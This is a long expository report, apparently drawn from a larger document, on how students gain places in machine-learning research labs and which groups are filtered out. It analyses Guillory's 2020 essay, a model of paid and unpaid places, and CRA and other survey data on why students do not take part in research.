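# How students get into machine-learning research labs, and who is left out

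## How students come to be mentored in machine-learning labs

Machine learning is the part of computer science that studies programs that learn from data. Universities do much of their research on it in labs, small groups that form around one professor. Many labs take on undergraduates and other beginners as mentees, whom they train by giving them a share of the research. These places can be paid or unpaid, and labs often fill them without a public application. Ability helps a student get a place, but so do knowing that undergraduates can do research at all, being able to afford to work unpaid, being willing to write to a professor, and having a friend in the group. Each of these other four factors acts as a filter if it is less common in some groups of students than among equally able students in other groups. Most of the evidence on such filters concerns computing or science students in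 the United States and does not separate machine learning from other subjects.

### Who does what in a lab

The professor raises the money, sets the broad direction and writes the recommendation letters. Postdocs, who already have a doctorate and stay for a few years on a fixed-term contract, run projects of their own. PhD students do most of the daily research. Undergraduates come and go by the semester, and a PhD student usually mentors them day to day. For the first month or two, newcomers take up more of their mentor's time than they save.

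Machine learning is a fairly easy field for beginners to start research in. A biology lab can spend thousands of dollars on materials in a few days, whereas a computing student needs a laptop and an account on a shared server. The first task is often to load a dataset or run a baseline, which is the existing method that the lab's new one has to beat. Later the student might run the new method on several datasets, build a test that compares it with its rivals, or draft the methods and results sections of the paper. A sound idea can become a draft in about six months, and conferences decide on submissions within about three more. A second-year student therefore has a fair chance of co-authoring a paper before applying to PhD programmes, usually with the PhD student on the project as first author.

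Students who spend less than ten hours a week on research rarely make much progress. Twenty hours is better, which is equivalent to a part-time job. In return they get course credit, an hourly wage or nothing, depending on the university and the lab's grants. Those who get nothing have to cover rent and food from savings, family or another job, and twenty hours of research a week leaves little time for another job.

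### The ways in

Some students join a lab through a class, when they do well on an open-ended final project and continue it after the course with a teaching assistant who belongs to the lab. Others write to a professor they have never met. Others hear from a friend in the lab that it needs help. Students without such a contact may never learn about the places that labs fill through these informal referrals. Some labs do advertise openings on department mailing lists, job boards or posters.

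Summer programmes are the most formal route. The best known in the United States is Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU), through which the National Science Foundation pays universities to host students for mentored research. *Gauging the Health of the Computing Research Ecosystem* (Rorrer, George and Melton, 2026) puts the number of undergraduates in REU's computing programmes at about 735 a year. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of PhD-granting computing departments in the United States and Canada, counted 169,528 students working towards a bachelor's degree in computer science in the departments that responded. That is more than 200 students for every REU place, and it excludes those at colleges without a PhD programme. The REU applications that Rorrer and colleagues studied also required a letter from at least one faculty member, so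 even applicants to this formal route needed a professor who knew them well enough to write one.

### What an early place is worth

For a student who wants a research career, an early place in a lab is mainly useful for getting into a PhD programme. The University of Washington's Allen School receives over 3,500 applications a year for its computing PhD and aims to start about 50 to 60 students, according to its *Ph.D. Admissions* page. The school says its admissions committee ignores scores on the GRE, the standard US test for graduate applicants, and that the students it admits have an average undergraduate grade of 3.8 out of 4. With no test scores and grades bunched near the top, research is one of the few remaining ways to tell applicants apart. Each year the school also admits a very small number of students who lack part of the usual computing background but show "exceptional research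 promise".

The number of applicants is also growing faster than the number of places. Among 63 departments that reported every year, CRA found that international applications to computing PhDs rose by 88% and domestic ones by 44% between 2022 and 2025, while the number of new computer-science PhD students fell by 15% in the last year.

The best data on how much earlier research helps PhD applicants come from one large public university in the United States and cover every field it teaches. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 PhD applications made there between 2013 and 2023, mainly to study applicants who change discipline. Its fullest model, which uses 80,964 of the applications, also includes whether the applicant had done an REU or similar mentored research. Applicants who had were 8.1 percentage points more likely to get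 an offer than others applying to the same programme in the same year, after adjusting for grades, test scores, the rank of the undergraduate university and demographic background. The average chance of an offer was 15.0%. By comparison, one full grade point was associated with an increase of 14.1 percentage points, and a degree from one of the world's top 25 universities with an increase of 11.7.

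These are associations, and the 8.1 points probably overstate how much research experience helps. Summer programmes pick students who already have a good letter, and the keenest students are the ones who apply (self-selection). The model does not account for keenness or the content of the letters. Among applicants who enrolled, those with earlier research experience graduated no faster than the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.96, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.09). Perhaps committees overrate the experience, or perhaps the students who got in without it had to be outstanding in some other way, which would hide a real benefit.

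Recommendation letters are probably the larger part of what a lab gives a student. A lecturer with three hundred students can report little beyond a grade, whereas a research mentor has watched the student get stuck and recover. The recommender's standing also seems to matter. Xiang and colleagues recorded each recommender's h-index, the largest number h such that the person has h papers with at least h citations each. Each additional point for an applicant's most-cited recommender was associated with an increase of roughly a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of admission. On that estimate, having a letter from a professor with an index of 60 instead of 20 is associated with an increase of about four percentage points, though the coefficient is rounded and the true figure could be half that.

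Having a recommender who publishes in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the penalty for switching disciplines. That estimate was not statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance between fields, but it was on two others. The finding is relevant to machine learning because students can enter the subject from several degrees. Relevant training for NYU's *PhD in Data Science* includes mathematics, statistics and engineering as well as computer science, and its committee also welcomes applicants with research or work experience in data science.

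Students also get publications from a place in a lab. Dettmers (2018), a machine-learning researcher advising PhD applicants, called publications direct evidence of research skill and noted that readers assume the first author did most of the work. He did not think research should crowd out everything else, and preferred one strong research letter plus good letters about an internship and a class to three research letters of falling quality. Expectations seem to have risen since, at least in neighbouring fields. In *Using Large Language Models as a Co-Author in Undergraduate Quantum Group Research* (2026), a mathematician at Texas A&M University who has advised seven REU groups writes that the programmes used to be more about experience, and that people now expect students to publish. The mathematician also wonders whether a proof made with a computer's help still demonstrates what an admissions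 committee is looking for.

Students can also pay for a course that aims to produce a paper. Futurism describes Algoverse, a 12-week online course for high-school and college students that costs $3,325 and expects participants to submit work to AI conferences. If papers become easier to produce or buy, committees may rely more on letters from people they trust, which would make a place in a known lab more valuable.

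These figures cover computing as a whole and don't separate out machine learning. They are still a reasonable stand-in, because machine learning is a large part of computing research. Inside Higher Ed reported from the 2023 Taulbee survey that 28% of new computing doctorates were in machine learning or AI more broadly.

### How many students get one

Most computing undergraduates have not done research. The usual source for this is the Data Buddies Survey, which CRA runs among computing students in North America. CRA's *Understanding Why Many Undergraduate Students Don't Participate in Research* (2018) puts the share with no formal research experience at 72% in the 2017 round. According to the article's notes, 7,361 students said they had none, which is 77% of the 9,610 who answered the question and 72% of all 10,282 in the survey.

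Neither figure is the share of students who graduate without research experience, because the survey asked about college "so far" and 34% of the students without experience still planned to get some. Others did not know of any openings, had no time or preferred an internship. CRA counted only experiences that a student had applied for, so someone who joined a lab through a class project without applying could truthfully have answered no. The survey's latest annual report, on the fall 2024 round, covers 13,578 undergraduates but gives no participation rate, according to CRA's published tables, so this report still uses the 2017 figure.

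It roughly matches national data for all subjects. Rorrer and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 22% of US seniors reported any undergraduate research. They also report that, across subjects, Asian and White students do research more often than Black and Hispanic students, and women more often than men. First-generation students (those whose parents did not go to college) do research less often than others. Black students at historically Black colleges do research more often than those at mostly White institutions, which suggests that the college matters as well as the student.

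Part of the shortage comes from having many students per professor. The median department in CRA's count has about 34 bachelor's students per tenure-track professor. The median is 41 at public universities and 23 at private ones. If each professor took on two undergraduates a year, they would reach about 5% of students in the median public department and 9% in the median private one.

The table shows who is in the pool at each stage, using the newest Taulbee figures for computer science. The enrolment and degree figures are for 2024–25, and those for new PhD students are for 2025–26.

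| Group | Enrolled for a bachelor's | Bachelor's degrees awarded | New PhD students | All PhD students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, of those with known gender | 24.4% | 25.1% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Black, of US residents | 8.2% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Hispanic, of US residents | 15.7% | 10.9% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Nonresidents, of all students | 13.0% | 14.0% | 64.1% | 57.2% |

Women make up about a quarter of students at every stage, so whatever keeps them out of computing mostly acts before they enrol. The share of Black students drops sharply between enrolment and the bachelor's degree, partly perhaps because students leave and partly because a more diverse intake may take four years to show up among graduates. The Hispanic share also falls at that point, then nearly halves between the bachelor's degree and the start of a PhD, when a recommendation letter from a lab would matter most. That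 second drop is equally consistent with research places filtering students out and with graduates preferring a salary. The PhD shares also rest on small numbers. CRA found 37 Black and 46 Hispanic US residents among 2,803 new computer-science PhD students, and race was unknown for about a sixth of the residents.

Low-income students are already underrepresented among computing undergraduates before labs choose whom to take. According to CRA, 26.3% of computing undergraduates in departments that report the data hold a Pell Grant, the federal grant for students from low-income families, compared with 31.6% of undergraduates nationally.

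### How small gaps compound

Even mild filters can have a large effect when there are several in a row. Suppose students from two groups of equal size must get past four steps to reach a place, the number that Guillory described in a 2020 essay. If 80% of the first group gets past each step, about 41% reach a place (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If 70% of the second group gets past each step, about 24% do. A gap of ten points at each step, which might look minor in a study of that step alone, therefore leaves the second group with fewer than three places for every five that go to the first.

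The rates in this illustration are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the steps are independent. In reality they are related. A professor's daughter, for example, is likely to know that labs take undergraduates, to be able to afford an unpaid summer, and to find it easy to write to a professor she doesn't know. If the same students passed all four steps, 80% of one group and 70% of the other would reach a place, and the gap would not grow. The real outcome is presumably somewhere between these two cases. The multiplication is exact only when each rate is measured among the students who passed the step before, and a survey of one step in one population cannot provide such rates.

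## A 2020 essay on four filters, and its arithmetic of paid and unpaid places

Devin Guillory, then at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Combating Anti-Blackness in the AI Community* (2020) during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. It is an essay for colleagues, not a study, and mostly covers admissions, hiring, pay and the uses of AI. Only two short passages discuss how labs choose mentees. Together they list four filters, and one passage includes a small model that any department could fill in with its own numbers.

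Guillory sorts the sources of racial inequality into physical resources (money, computing power, free time), social resources (who a person knows) and measures such as test scores. Mentoring connects the three, because money and contacts help a student get into a lab, and the recommendation letters and papers that follow then count as measures of talent. Some of those students later become PhD students and choose the next mentees.

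### Mentees and their department

Guillory asks professors to look at whom they have recommended in the past five years, and says the list is probably "even less diverse than the department in which we work". Guillory suggests four reasons: some students don't know research places exist, some are uncomfortable approaching a professor, some can't work unpaid when the lab has no money for them, and some don't know anyone already in the lab.

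The essay has no figures for any lab's mentees. On money, Guillory cites a tenfold gap in median wealth between White and Black families in the United States. On social ties, Guillory cites a 2013 survey in which 75% of White Americans had entirely White social networks. That survey covered the general public, and students on a racially mixed campus may well know a wider range of people. Guillory offers no data on awareness or comfort with professors.

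The national figures from Rorrer and colleagues fit the prediction for race but not for gender, since women do research more often than men. It is also unclear whether "department" means the students or the professors. A lab's mentees could easily be less diverse than the department's students but more diverse than its professors.

One professor's list would be weak evidence either way. Suppose a professor has written letters for 20 students in a department where 5% of students are Black. Even a professor who picked mentees at random would have a 36% chance of having no Black student on the list (0.95 to the 20th power). A department would have to pool many professors' lists for the comparison to be meaningful.

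Guillory's remedies match the reasons fairly closely. Professors can approach promising students from underrepresented groups in their classes, so the students don't have to ask first. They can publish clear instructions for joining the lab, and take part in summer REU programmes aimed at these groups. If their campus has too few such students, they can build ties with other campuses. PhD students can recruit more of their peers as mentors and help find money to pay undergraduates.

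Publishing instructions costs almost nothing and should help with awareness, but it does not help a student who needs a wage. Approaching students in class still depends on the professor's judgment of who is promising, and Guillory doubts that anyone can judge research potential objectively. The essay does not report testing any of these remedies.

### Feeder schools and historically Black colleges

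Guillory also thinks that departments recruit from too few places. The essay cites a count in which ten computer-science programmes trained more than half of US computer-science professors. The count's title refers to professors at top universities, so the concentration across all departments may be lower. If those ten programmes have trouble attracting or keeping Black students, every department that draws its PhD students and lab visitors from them will have fewer Black candidates to recruit.

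Guillory's alternative source is the country's historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), which opened before the mid-1960s to educate Black Americans. Guillory writes that the 101 HBCUs award more computer-science bachelor's degrees to Black students than the 115 R1 universities do, though they enroll a tenth as many students. R1 is the top research tier in the standard classification of US universities. According to *Top Tier Research Status for HBCUs*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, the threshold since 2025 has been $50 million of research spending and 70 research doctorates a year. No HBCU had R1 status in 2023. PhD committees reward research experience, so applicants from colleges with less research start at a disadvantage. Guillory names a dozen HBCUs that graduate many Black computer scientists and suggests that each department check how connected it is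 to them.

The comparison with R1 universities is probably no longer true. CSET's *Expanding the Reach* puts the HBCU share of Black students' AI-related bachelor's degrees at about 21% in 2011 and 15% in 2021. (CSET counts several kinds of engineering as AI-related, along with computer science.) The number of these degrees grew at HBCUs over the decade, but it grew faster elsewhere. A directory from HBCU Levers (2015) implies that HBCUs awarded a combined total of about 450 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2012–13. In the Computing Research Association's *Bachelor's Programs* tables for 2024–25, the PhD-granting departments surveyed awarded 1,518 to Black US residents. Roughly five in six of those departments are at R1 universities. HBCUs would have had to nearly triple their 2012–13 output to match the R1 departments.

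Guillory's list also needs updating. It omits Morgan State University, which is in CSET's top ten for Black graduates in AI-related subjects. The University of Phoenix and the University of Maryland's online campus are also in the top ten. Their students are unlikely to have a lab nearby or a teaching assistant who belongs to one, and ties with HBCUs alone would not reach them.

Guillory's point about research money is better supported. HBCUs received 0.91% of federal research and development spending in fiscal 2023, although they make up 3.2% of four-year colleges, according to the Center for American Progress' *New Data Reveal Disproportionately Low R&D Funds Awarded to HBCUs*. Many HBCUs are small, so their share of science and engineering bachelor's degrees is a fairer comparison. That share is 1.6%, calculated from *Degrees awarded by HBCUs and TCCUs, by degree level and field area*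 (2026), a table from the National Science Foundation's statistics centre. By that measure, HBCUs get a little over half the average funding per graduate. They also award one science or engineering doctorate for every 40 bachelor's degrees, compared with one for every 17 nationally. Since PhD students do most of the day-to-day mentoring, a college with few of them has fewer places to offer.

Rorrer and colleagues, however, reported higher research participation among Black students at HBCUs. If that also holds in computing, the disadvantage of HBCU applicants may come less from a lack of research experience than from who writes their recommendation letters. Xiang and colleagues linked letter writers' citations to admission, and professors with heavy teaching loads and little research money usually have fewer citations.

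### How large is the drop between degrees?

Black students earn more than 4% of computer-science bachelor's degrees but at most 1% of doctorates, which is Guillory's main evidence that PhD programmes lose them. Newer figures depend heavily on who is counted in the total.

In the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* tables for 2024–25, Black US residents earned 14 of 1,909 doctorates, or 0.7%, so little has changed on Guillory's measure. But international students earned at least half of the 1,909 doctorates and only 14% of the bachelor's degrees, so they lower the Black share much more at the doctoral stage. Among US residents of known race, the Black share falls from 5.2% of bachelor's degrees to 2.6% of doctorates, a halving rather than a fivefold drop.

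NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* covers the whole country, so its count of doctorates is fuller than CRA's. It shows that of the 655 computer-science doctorates awarded to citizens and permanent residents in 2024, 30 went to Black recipients. CSET's *A Byte Out of the Gap* has national figures for both degrees but defines the field more broadly.

| Black students' share of degrees | Bachelor's | Doctorates |
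|---|---|---|
| Guillory's figures, all graduates | over 4% | 1% or less |
| CRA, 2024–25, all graduates | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| CRA, 2024–25, US residents of known race | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| NCSES, 2024, all graduates | – | 1.7% |
| NCSES, 2024, citizens and permanent residents | – | 4.6% |
| CSET, 2021, AI-related subjects, all graduates | 7.5% | 3% |

A gap remains, but it is smaller than Guillory's figures suggest and may be narrowing. In NCSES's *U.S. citizen and permanent resident research doctorate recipients*, which covers computing more broadly, Black graduates earned 38 of 799 doctorates in 2019 (4.8%) and 66 of 1,103 in 2024 (6.0%). NCSES changed how it classifies fields in 2021, which could account for part of the rise.

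The timing of the drop also matters for Guillory's argument, because if research places were the main obstacle, the Black share of students should fall at the start of the PhD. Among US residents in CRA's departments, that share is almost the same for new PhD students (4.7%) as for bachelor's graduates (4.8%), and is lower only for those finishing the PhD. That could mean more Black students leave before finishing, or that this year's graduates started when fewer Black students were entering. CRA's bachelor's figures also leave out colleges without a PhD programme, including many HBCUs, so the pool of potential applicants probably has a higher Black share than 4.8%.

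The numbers for machine learning are tiny. NCSES counted six Black citizens or permanent residents among 295 new doctorates in artificial intelligence in 2024, and none among 220 in data mining and machine learning. Only 58 of those 220 went to citizens or permanent residents, so if Black students' share there were the same 4.6% as in computer science, a year with none would still occur about once every fifteen years. In any case, many machine-learning PhDs are officially computer-science degrees.

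### The model of paid and unpaid places

Guillory's model starts from the number of undergraduates a department can mentor:

C = U + P

Here C is the total capacity, U is the number of unpaid places, and P is the number of paid places. Guillory assumes that only well-off students can take the unpaid places, while students of every background share the paid ones.

Suppose a department has 100 places, 60 of them unpaid, and half its students are well-off. The well-off students take all 60 unpaid places and half of the 40 paid ones, which makes 80. The other students get the remaining 20. A well-off student is then four times as likely as another student to have a place, even though the labs have treated every applicant alike.

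More generally, if a fraction w of students are well-off, they get U + wP places and the others get (1 − w)P. Dividing by the size of each group shows that a well-off student's chance is 1 + U/(wP) times anyone else's. This advantage depends on the ratio of unpaid to paid places, not on the size of the department, and it grows as the well-off group shrinks. If only a fifth of the students were well-off, each would have 8.5 times the chance of a student who wasn't.

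The model divides students by money, so relating it to Guillory's conclusion about race requires an assumption about how many Black students are well-off. Suppose the department has 1,000 students, so that 16% of the well-off and 4% of the rest get a place. If a quarter of its Black students are well-off, compared with half of all students, about 7% of Black students get a place against 10% overall. This gap is sizeable but much smaller than the one between well-off students and the rest. The one-quarter figure is invented, and the true share will differ between universities.

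The assumption that poorer students never take unpaid places is too strong, because some live at home, borrow, or do research on top of an evening job. If they take unpaid places at half the rate of the well-off, the 60 unpaid places split 40 to 20, and adding the paid places gives the well-off 60 and the rest 40. The table shows how many of the 100 places go to the less well-off half under other assumptions.

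| Rate at which the less well-off take unpaid places | 20 unpaid | 60 unpaid | 90 unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| A quarter of the well-off rate | 44 | 32 | 23 |
| Half the well-off rate | 47 | 40 | 35 |
| The same rate | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Guillory writes that any department should be able to work out U and P fairly easily, and that the result would show how skewed the system is. Judging by the table, it would show only part of the skew. With 60 unpaid places, less well-off students could hold between 20 and 50 places, depending on how many of them manage to work unpaid. A department would also need to know who holds its unpaid places, for instance by checking how many of those students have Pell Grants.

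Paid places are not equally open to everyone either. Russell and Dye (2014), in *Promoting REU participation from students in underrepresented groups*, examined why many mathematics REUs get few applications from these students. In CERP's *Stipends and Student Participation in Undergraduate Research*, a review for CRA's evaluation centre, Kristi Kelly drew on Russell and Dye and others to list money problems that a stipend does not solve. A summer stipend ends with the summer, and a student who gives up a year-round job for it may lose that job's benefits. Family duties keep some students from moving away for the summer, and a stipend affects some students' financial aid. If such problems led less well-off students to take paid places at three quarters of the well-off rate, they would have 17 places instead of 20 under Guillory's strict version of the model.

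The model also treats capacity as fixed, which matters most for policy. Guillory wants universities to end unpaid research work and to find money for undergraduates, and the two have to go together. If the department in the example banned unpaid places without finding new money, it would have 40 places left. Less well-off students would get half of them, or 20, the same number as before. Their share would rise from 20% to 50% only because 60 well-off students had lost their places. The 20 might still benefit from fairer competition for PhD places.

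Directing the existing money to students who need it would do more. If all 40 paid places went to less well-off students and the well-off kept the 60 unpaid ones, the split would be 60 to 40 with no extra spending. The federal work-study programme in the United States works somewhat like this. In *Successful and sustainable undergraduate research in data science*, Hendricks (2023) tells professors who want to start an undergraduate group that the government pays up to 75% of the wages of students who qualify. At the full subsidy, a lab could hire four of these students for what it pays one ordinary research assistant.

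### How many places are unpaid, and who takes them

Nobody seems to have published a national count of unpaid undergraduate research places, in machine learning or in computing as a whole, so the 60 in the example is only an illustration. Neither Guillory nor Hendricks gives numbers for U or P, but Hendricks calls income perhaps the largest barrier to research and notes that when places are unpaid, only students who can afford to volunteer will take part.

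The cost of an unpaid place to a student is easier to estimate. Hendricks suggests asking for at least 12 hours a week for at least eight months, or about 420 hours. At $15 an hour, an unpaid student would give up about $6,300. For comparison, PNPI's *HBCU FactSheet* (2026) puts the average Pell Grant among HBCU students who receive federal aid at $5,050. Among all HBCU students, 64.3% already take a federal loan, compared with 34.5% of students overall. CSET cites studies in which Black students were twice as likely as other students to work full-time and to care for family members, so they may lack time as much as money.

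Places that offer course credit fall between paid and unpaid ones. Hendricks recommends credit as a possible substitute for wages. Credit doesn't cover the rent, but if the research replaces a class the student would have taken anyway, the research doesn't take extra hours away from a job. If the student has to enrol in additional credits and pay tuition for them, the place costs more than an unpaid one. A department that counted its places for Guillory's model would have to decide which of these cases its credit places resemble.

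Data on how many visiting students bring their own funding, and who pays for them, are just as hard to find. Some live on family money. Others have scholarships from a government or a home university, which has already selected them. If ten visitors living on family money joined the example department as extra mentees, the well-off would hold 90 of 110 places, and the less well-off would still have their 20. A lab with a free desk but little money might be tempted to take such visitors in place of paid students. That would do more harm, because losing ten paid places would leave the less well-off with 15.

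### Two surveys of students who took paid places

The most direct research on how much pay matters to undergraduates comes from two surveys of REU participants, all of whom had accepted a paid summer place. For the first, *Factors influencing participants' selection of individual REU sites* (Economy, Martin and Kennedy, 2013), nine programmes passed a questionnaire to their students. According to CERP's review, 61 students answered. Given a list of ten factors, 69% marked the stipend as important in accepting their place and 64% marked the focus of the research project, a difference of about three people.

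The 2014 follow-up had more respondents and asked them to rate each factor from 1 to 6. This time the research project came first, with an average of 5.16, followed by the stipend at 4.92 and the date of the offer at 4.54. The researchers also asked students who had turned down other kinds of opportunity why they preferred the REU. Of these students, 23% mentioned the stipend, making it the fourth most common reason after getting research experience, doing something new and the location.

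These results show little about whether money matters a lot to students, or whether it matters less than intellectual interest, even though the project came first in the larger survey. The questionnaires listed only the word "stipend", so students might have been rating either the fact of being paid or the amount. Students with several offers rated it no higher than those with one, which suggests that the amount rarely decided between programmes. But only about 15 people, a quarter of the participants in the first survey, had more than one offer, and the stipends they were offered may have been similar.

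The bigger difficulty for Guillory's argument is that everyone in both surveys had already got past the filter. The samples excluded students who couldn't leave a year-round job for a summer stipend and those who ruled out research after hearing that the local lab didn't pay. In both surveys, different groups of students valued the stipend about equally. Money may matter equally to everyone, or the students for whom it mattered most may never have applied, and the poorer students who did apply may have happened to be in circumstances similar to those of their richer classmates.

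A better test would be for a department to turn some of its unpaid places into paid ones and compare the share of Pell Grant holders among its mentees before and after, ideally alongside a similar department that changed nothing. Asking students who have not done research whether pay deterred them is cheaper, and CRA's Data Buddies Survey does this.

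## What computing students say keeps them out of research

In the Data Buddies Survey, few of the computing students who gave reasons for not doing research mentioned pay. This is evidence against Hendricks's view that income is perhaps the largest barrier, and against the role of money in Guillory's model. The strength of this evidence depends on which students CRA asked for their reasons, and that has changed between rounds.

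### The survey and its most common answers

Departments volunteer for the survey and pass it on to their students. Kane (2024), in *How representative are Data Buddies departments compared to computing departments overall?*, compared the 147 institutions in the 2023 round with all US institutions that award computing degrees. The survey has too many doctorate-granting institutions and too few community colleges, master's-level institutions and Hispanic-serving institutions, so it mostly reaches students who have research labs on their own campus. Students elsewhere have fewer research places nearby and may also know less about research places.

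In 2017 CRA asked students with no formal research experience whether they planned to get some before graduating. The 1,702 who said no and the 3,059 who were undecided could choose any number of six reasons. The most common was a preference for something more practical, such as an internship, followed by not knowing of any openings and then lack of time. Fewer students said they had no interest, that research had never occurred to them, or that it paid too little or nothing.

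CRA's newer public reports, *DBS annualReport 2023* and *DBS annualReport 2024*, describe students' backgrounds and the courses they took before college, but not their reasons for staying out of research. The latest published answers therefore appear to be from 2020.

Few computing students want a research career, which helps explain their preference for internships. CRA's *Data Buddies 2023 Department Report* for Montana State University includes comparison figures for undergraduates at other PhD-granting institutions. Of these students, 62% most wanted to work in industry and 5% in academia. A quarter had done an internship or similar work placement, and 9% had been research assistants outside a formal REU.

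Some students may not realise that research can serve the same purpose as an internship. When CRA asked students who had done formal research what motivated them, 63% chose building work experience or a résumé, the most common of 17 reasons. In 2018 CRA advised departments to advertise research places on websites and notice boards, and to hold sessions on the benefits of research compared with internships. An internship might still be the better choice for a student who wants to become a software engineer.

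### Who doesn't know about research places

CRA's *First generation college students significantly less likely to have had an REU* (2015) used answers from 515 computing undergraduates in their fourth or fifth year. First-generation students were less likely than others to have had an REU, even among students with the highest grades in their major. Lack of interest did not seem to be the reason, since 41% of first-generation second-years were interested in an REU, compared with 43% of other second-years. The table shows CRA's findings on awareness and pay.

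| Parents' highest qualification | Unaware of openings, among students with grades above 3.5 | Said REUs didn't pay well enough, among final-year students without one |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a bachelor's degree | 48% | 23% |
| Bachelor's degree | 50% | 23% |
| Graduate degree | 25% | 31% |

The divide in awareness of REU programmes is between students whose parents have graduate degrees and everyone else. CRA concluded that the programmes might make a special effort to reach first-generation students, but outreach only to them would miss students whose parents stopped at a bachelor's degree, who were as likely to be unaware. A parent who went to graduate school has probably seen how labs work and can tell a son or daughter that professors take undergraduates, while a parent with a bachelor's degree may have finished university without entering a lab.

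These percentages come from small groups, because many of the 515 students had grades below 3.5. If each group had 50 students, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 48% versus 25% in about one survey in 60. With 30 students in each group, it would do so in about one in 16. Confirming the pattern would take a larger survey.

The 2020 round had more students but divided them by income instead of parents' education. CRA's *Compared to Peers, Students from Low-Income Backgrounds Report Less Awareness* compared 868 students from low-income families with 2,306 others. It counted students as low-income if they described their family's position when they were growing up as poor, below average or lower middle class. None of the students had done formal research or planned to, and each could choose up to three reasons.

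Low-income students were more likely than their peers to say that research had never occurred to them and that they didn't know of any openings. They were less likely to say that they had no interest or preferred something more practical. The two groups did not differ significantly in their concern about pay and time. CRA took this as a sign that low-income students are more open to research, but need more information and individual encouragement.

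The results on awareness and interest partly depend on each other. If more low-income students rule out research simply because they have heard little about it, a smaller share of those who rule it out will have a real objection. The limit of three answers has a similar effect, since a student who ticks both "never occurred to me" and "not aware" has only one choice left. Even so, the results do not support the idea that low-income students stay away because research interests them less.

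### How often students mention pay

People who work with students, such as Hendricks and Koppelson, often see money as the main problem. Koppelson writes in *The Next Generation of Researchers Can't Afford to Wait* that the pressure on computing research "lands differently" for undergraduates in financial hardship.

Pay was the least common reason students gave for not doing research across several years of CERP surveys. In 2017, 21% of the students asked cited it, and in 2020, 14% did. Only 10% to 15% of students cited pay in each of the groups CERP looked at separately because they are underrepresented in computing or likely to have more money worries. The 2020 comparison by income was large enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points, so if pay put off low-income students much more than others among those surveyed, the difference should have shown up.

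The drop from 21% to 14% does not show that pay became less of a problem. CERP warns that the question went to different groups of students in the two years. CERP says everyone without research experience was asked in 2017, but CRA's article says students who planned to do research were not asked. Either way, the 2020 group was narrower and left out undecided students. Students could also choose any number of reasons in 2017 but at most three in 2020, which would tend to lower the count for the reasons they considered least important.

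If the change in who answered explains the whole drop, about 25% of the undecided students in 2017 must have cited pay. That would mean pay matters more to students who might still do research than to those who have ruled it out. But the limit of three reasons could explain the drop equally well.

Low-income students chose "I don't have time" about as often as their peers, and they mentioned preferring internships less often. Both answers could also reflect a need for money, since one student might work twenty hours a week in a shop and another might prefer internships because they pay. If so, low-income students should have given both answers more often than their peers.

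A more serious problem is that students can't object to the pay for a research position they don't know exists. This may explain why, in the 2015 figures, students whose parents had graduate degrees cited pay most often. If only students who knew of openings could cite pay, dividing the 23% of first-generation students who cited it by the 52% who knew of openings gives 44%. The same calculation gives 46% for students whose parents have bachelor's degrees and 41% for those whose parents have graduate degrees. These are only rough illustrations, because the awareness and pay figures cover different sets of students, but they make the three groups look much more alike.

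More students might therefore mention pay as a barrier if departments advertised their research places better. In a department where most places are unpaid, some students who now say they have never heard of research would learn about it and find they can't afford to do it.

### The students CRA did not ask

The 2020 question covers students who gave up on research after learning that a lab wouldn't pay them. It leaves out everyone who still wanted a place, such as students whose REU applications were rejected, whose emails to professors went unanswered, or who were waiting for a paid place. Money is most likely to matter to these students, because they know about research and want to do it. The surveys of REU participants by Economy and colleagues also leave them out.

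In 2017 this group made up about a third of the students without research experience. If CRA had asked them too and 40% had cited pay, the figure for all students without experience would have been about 28% instead of 21%. The 40% is invented, but even if money affected this group that strongly, only a minority of all students without experience would have cited pay.

The 2017 list also had no answer for students who had been turned down by a lab or who didn't feel good enough to apply. Lack of confidence could well be common. In the 2023 comparison figures, undergraduates on average rated their confidence in passing their computing courses at 4.22 out of 5, but their confidence in being a capable researcher at 3.36.

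*Discussing Barriers for Undergraduate Students to Participate in Research Experiences* describes students whom the 2020 question would have missed. In it, staff at West Virginia University report that hundreds of students fill in a form each semester to express interest in research, but only a fraction go on to find a mentor. Those who drop out evidently know that research places exist, so something else must explain why they stop. Some may have lost interest, since filling in the form commits them to nothing.

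### A similar question for science students

Boyd and Lazar (2024), in *Undergraduate Research Science Capital*, surveyed 833 students of the physical and life sciences at four public R1 universities in the southeastern United States between April and October 2022. They put a similar question to all 593 students who had not done research, including those who hoped to. The survey offered the same six reasons as CRA's 2017 list, plus a box for anything else.

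The most common reason was not knowing of openings (68.7%), followed by lack of time (52.9%). A third preferred an internship, 27.1% had never considered research and 22.3% were not interested. Only 7.6% said the available places paid badly or not at all. Across the whole sample, 68.1% hoped to do research in future, which means many of the students CRA left out in 2020 could answer this survey.

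| Survey | Who gave reasons | Number of reasons allowed | Cited pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA, 2017 | Students with no research experience who were undecided or planned none | Any number | 21% |
| CRA, 2020 | Students with no research experience who planned none | Up to three | 14% |
| Boyd and Lazar, 2022 | All students with no research experience | Any number | 7.6% |

This makes it less likely that CRA's figures for pay are low only because of whom it asked. But half of Boyd and Lazar's sample were in their first year of college, and many of them had probably not looked for a place yet, so they would have had little reason to know what labs pay. Only about 6.7% of the science students at the four universities were in the study, and students who care about research may have been more willing to answer. Pay and the supply of internships may also differ between science and computing.

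The study found no clear sign that poorer students were less likely to do research. Pell Grant holders made up 27.4% of the students who had done research and 22.6% of those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Half of the students with research experience had done some of it as part of a course. If most research in a sample is done in courses, the sample could show little effect of money even if money limits who can work unpaid in a lab.

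Boyd and Lazar also asked students to rate how factors affected their ability to do research, from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). Awareness of opportunities averaged 4.54 among students who had done research and 4.05 among those who hadn't. Outside jobs averaged 3.87 and 3.94, slightly negative for both groups, and the difference was not significant. The gap in awareness does not prove that awareness helped students get in, because finding a place may have led them to rate their awareness more highly.

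### What students mean by not knowing

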